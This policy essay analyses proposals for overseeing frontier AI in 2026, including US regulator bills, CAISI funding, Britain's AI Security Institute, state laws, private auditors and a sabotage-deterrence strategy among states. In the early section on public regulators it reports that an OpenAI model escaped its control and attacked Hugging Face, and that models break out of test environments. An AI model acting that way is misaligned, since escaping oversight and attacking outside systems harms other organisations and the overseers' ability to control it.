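By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three plans for a federal AI regulator, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous models, and allow states to keep stronger laws of their own.

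| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions by models |

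Supporters of a public regulator argue that companies cannot be trusted to evaluate themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. OpenAI had disclosed in July that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. This is a strong argument, because a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to stop looking for problems, and outsiders cannot look without its permission.

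The sums are also tiny. The highest figure under discussion for CAISI, $100 million a year, is about $3 of every $1 million the American economy produces, so Keyserling and Humphrey's dispute over how much spending the economy could bear does not apply here.

Congress has been slow to provide even this much. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. The rest of its $15 million is a loan from a federal technology fund. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered an amendment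 for $100 million, which he then withdrew. He acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the center would need. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news publication Transformer, traces the $20 million to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

Congress is debating an AI regulator's powers before it knows what they would cost, much as Truman's officials debated NSC-68 without knowing its cost. Congress could impose a legal requirement that the agency cannot carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for testing before release, which would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

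Developers would therefore set the regulator's workload, much as Hanoi set the level of effort in Vietnam. If $20 million paid for all the testing Congress wants in 2027, and the work doubled each year after that, the same budget would cover half the work in 2028 and about 3 percent in 2032. Better tools, including AI systems that run tests themselves, would make up some of the difference, but a flat budget would be enough only if they made up all of it.

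The Cold War record also suggests that a better-funded regulator would take on more duties. The SAFE AI Act already goes well beyond testing. Under it, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These duties may all be justified, but each requires staff who can tell whether a company is complying, so the work could outgrow even a larger budget, as containment's commitments did under NSC-68.

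Hashim and colleagues mainly object to the SAFE AI Act's timing. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the government would have its most drastic power without the standards and evaluators needed to judge when to use it. Critics of massive retaliation worried about a similar lack of lesser options.

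In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the models only days before they went offline. Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little apparent influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might change until a frightening incident creates sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. The Korean War created that kind of interest in defense spending, but by then officials were already working out the programs for NSC-68. In July, Obernolte estimated that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Before the next incident, it would be useful to work out in detail what that money would buy.

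### Narrower aims in Britain and New York

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ten days later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the change to a parliamentary committee and listed the risks the institute would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The government also announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

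The best reason to narrow the aims of AI oversight is that skilled testers are scarce and some harms are irreversible. Courts and existing regulators can act against a biased hiring program after someone complains, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. An institute that spreads its staff over every possible harm may do none of the work well.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who saw a retreat from safety in general to national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security. If they were right, the government gave up a promise it had been doing little to keep, as Nixon did when he stopped planning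 for two and a half wars.

Britain also funded the aims it kept. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, and notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The larger budget could explain this result as well as the narrower aims could. The institute has no regulatory powers of its own either, and depends on its links with other agencies and on companies' willingness to give it access.

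Britain's choice is risky because a neglected subject may turn out to matter, as South Korea did in 1950. An AI system that slants what millions of voters read might first be treated as a free speech issue, then become a security problem when a foreign government proves to be behind it. The institute would then have to build expertise in a subject it had set aside. It could reduce this risk cheaply by keeping a few people on the neglected subjects, so that someone would at least notice a change.

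American states have narrowed the aims of their AI laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some severe harms, but the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved from liability toward transparency, requiring large developers to publish their safety procedures. This aim is more modest and far easier to enforce, because an official can check that a document exists without judging whether the model is safe.

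The other way is to cover fewer companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Since only about five companies are at the frontier, a small office can hope to know them all. The threshold also spares startups a cost that might keep them from competing.

Revenue is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, much as industrial capacity was for Kennan. A laboratory funded by investors could train a very capable model and sell almost nothing. Lawmakers have not agreed on which developers to cover. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill would have excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer, while the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. It is safer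 to put the heavy duties on large companies while keeping some power to extend them to a smaller one whose models prove dangerous.

The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, which leaves the commitment in place. The delay helps if the authorities use the time to hire and train people. Otherwise, they will face the same shortage later.

### Private auditors in place of public testers

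Illinois will rely on independent auditors instead of employing its own testers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the Illinois law with those of California and New York. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an audit every year, starting in 2028.

Private firms can also pay for skills the government struggles to afford. Federal salaries reach only about $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes as a fraction of what even median AI talent earns in industry. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that fixed rules will always fall behind the technology. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he calls instead for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for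 results.

Auditors could arrive late, as Eisenhower's German divisions did. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the framework it reviewed would require building a private assessment industry from scratch, and that with only about five developers, government testing might be faster and more independent. Having so few customers is also a problem because, if five companies each buy one audit a year, an auditor who offends one of them risks losing a fifth of the market.

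A government that relies on audits still needs a few experts of its own to read the reports and the authority to act when a report finds problems. The draft of the Great American AI Act, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, would have required companies to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The White House has a weaker version of the same idea. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary, so these auditors will not be acting under law. The agreement also sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation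 could be effective, but only if the government and others work with the industry. The voluntary pledges may still have some value because they could give auditors experience before Illinois's requirement begins.

### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes another substitute, in which states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

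Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's project to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the rest. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it is complete, and a government that expects this has less reason to begin. The group calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers have recognized it.

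The threat is supposed to work because attacking an AI project is much cheaper than protecting one. Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of actions:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
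5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury its data centers, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The data centers would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

In one respect this threat is more believable than massive retaliation was, because a government that carries it out gets what it wanted. Sabotage removes the danger itself, whereas bombing Chinese cities would not have saved Quemoy. That makes the threat closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by reprisal.

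The harder problem is knowing when to act, because a training run does not cross a border. Suppose a state would lose *L* if its rival completed a dangerous project, and believes with probability *q* that the project is dangerous. An attack would succeed with probability *s*, and the state would lose *C* to retaliation. It then has a reason to attack when *q* > *C*/(*sL*). With *L* at 100, *C* at 5 and *s* at 0.5, the threshold is 10 percent, and a project that only just met it would be harmless nine times out of ten. If *C* rises to 40, the threshold becomes 80 percent, which prevents most mistaken attacks but also means the state can no longer credibly threaten a project whose purpose is in doubt.

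Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong on their own, so an attack can pass for an accident and do less diplomatic damage. But a government that blames faulty software for its failed training run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. To deter that government, the attacker has to reveal the sabotage, and the victim may then retaliate against the attacker's data centers. Morgenthau questioned Dulles about the same risk of retaliation for nuclear strikes.

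The proposal includes some answers to these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would place large data centers far from cities. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. They suggest that AI systems might one day conduct these inspections without revealing trade secrets. Their model for keeping both sides vulnerable is the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defenses.

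These measures would help, especially inspections, because they bear directly on *q*. But the measures would also take away much of the saving, because governments would need inspectors who understand frontier AI, legal access to company data centers, and negotiated rules on what counts as dangerous. Domestic oversight requires the same scarce means. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development as ineffective without verification. Verification would also make their own plan much safer, though they argue that states could use the threat of force to get it.

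Sabotage may also have to be repeated. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and expanded its program, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed it. That escalation from the second step of the ladder to the fourth took about fifteen years. An AI project might recover from an attack in months.

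Even if the threat worked perfectly, it would deter only a rival state's bid for dominance. It would not stop a chatbot from helping a criminal or a company from missing a flaw in its own model. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they pair deterrence with controls on AI chips and measures to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. A government that relied on the threat instead of oversight would be as poorly prepared for smaller dangers as Eisenhower was in Indochina.

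### Where the comparison fails

Truman could expand the armed forces by drafting people and teaching most of them their jobs in a few months, but CAISI cannot draft anyone. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more elsewhere, and he suggested bringing them in for tours of duty. A tenfold budget would not produce ten times as many testers within a year. But CAISI needs dozens or hundreds of people rather than millions, and Britain's institute shows that a government can hire more than 100 within a few years if it pays for them.

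Testers also need access to unreleased models. In June 2026 an executive order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would provide models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gave CAISI no role.

Authority is different because a government can grant or remove it almost overnight. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. More money would not have prevented any of this. A law defining CAISI's duties would make it harder to sideline, and could be more valuable than the extra $5 million in the bill the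 House committee approved.

Humphrey's case for a spending limit assumed a threat that would last for decades, but nobody knows whether the most dangerous period for AI will come soon or continue for a generation. If it comes soon, a rapid buildup makes sense even if the government could not sustain it. Annual budgets, and bills that take effect after 18 months, are better suited to a longer period of danger.

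Much of the expertise needed to oversee AI is inside the companies being overseen. The Pentagon also relied on private firms during the Cold War, but it was their customer and could reject a faulty aircraft. Allies such as West Germany supplied soldiers because they wanted help defending their own territory. An AI developer has some interest in safety but also wants to release its product before a competitor does, so its help is less dependable than West Germany's was.

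Trimming commitments damages an AI regulator's credibility less than it would have damaged Truman's or Johnson's, because the regulator does not face a single adversary. NSC-68 treated every commitment as part of one contest with the Soviet Union, but the dangers of AI are less connected. If Britain stops testing for bias, hackers do not become more capable, and no developer has reason to conclude that the institute will stop testing for biological weapons. But the government also has no single rival with whom it could negotiate the whole problem away, as Nixon did with part of his in Beijing.

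Gaddis has warned that a strategy copied from one period does not transfer to another, although the principles behind it can. The sabotage proposal comes closest to such copying, and it already faces conditions that differ from those of the Cold War. Each side could then photograph and count the other's missile silos, and a missile remained roughly as dangerous after ten years in its silo. But a data center looks much the same from above whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence.
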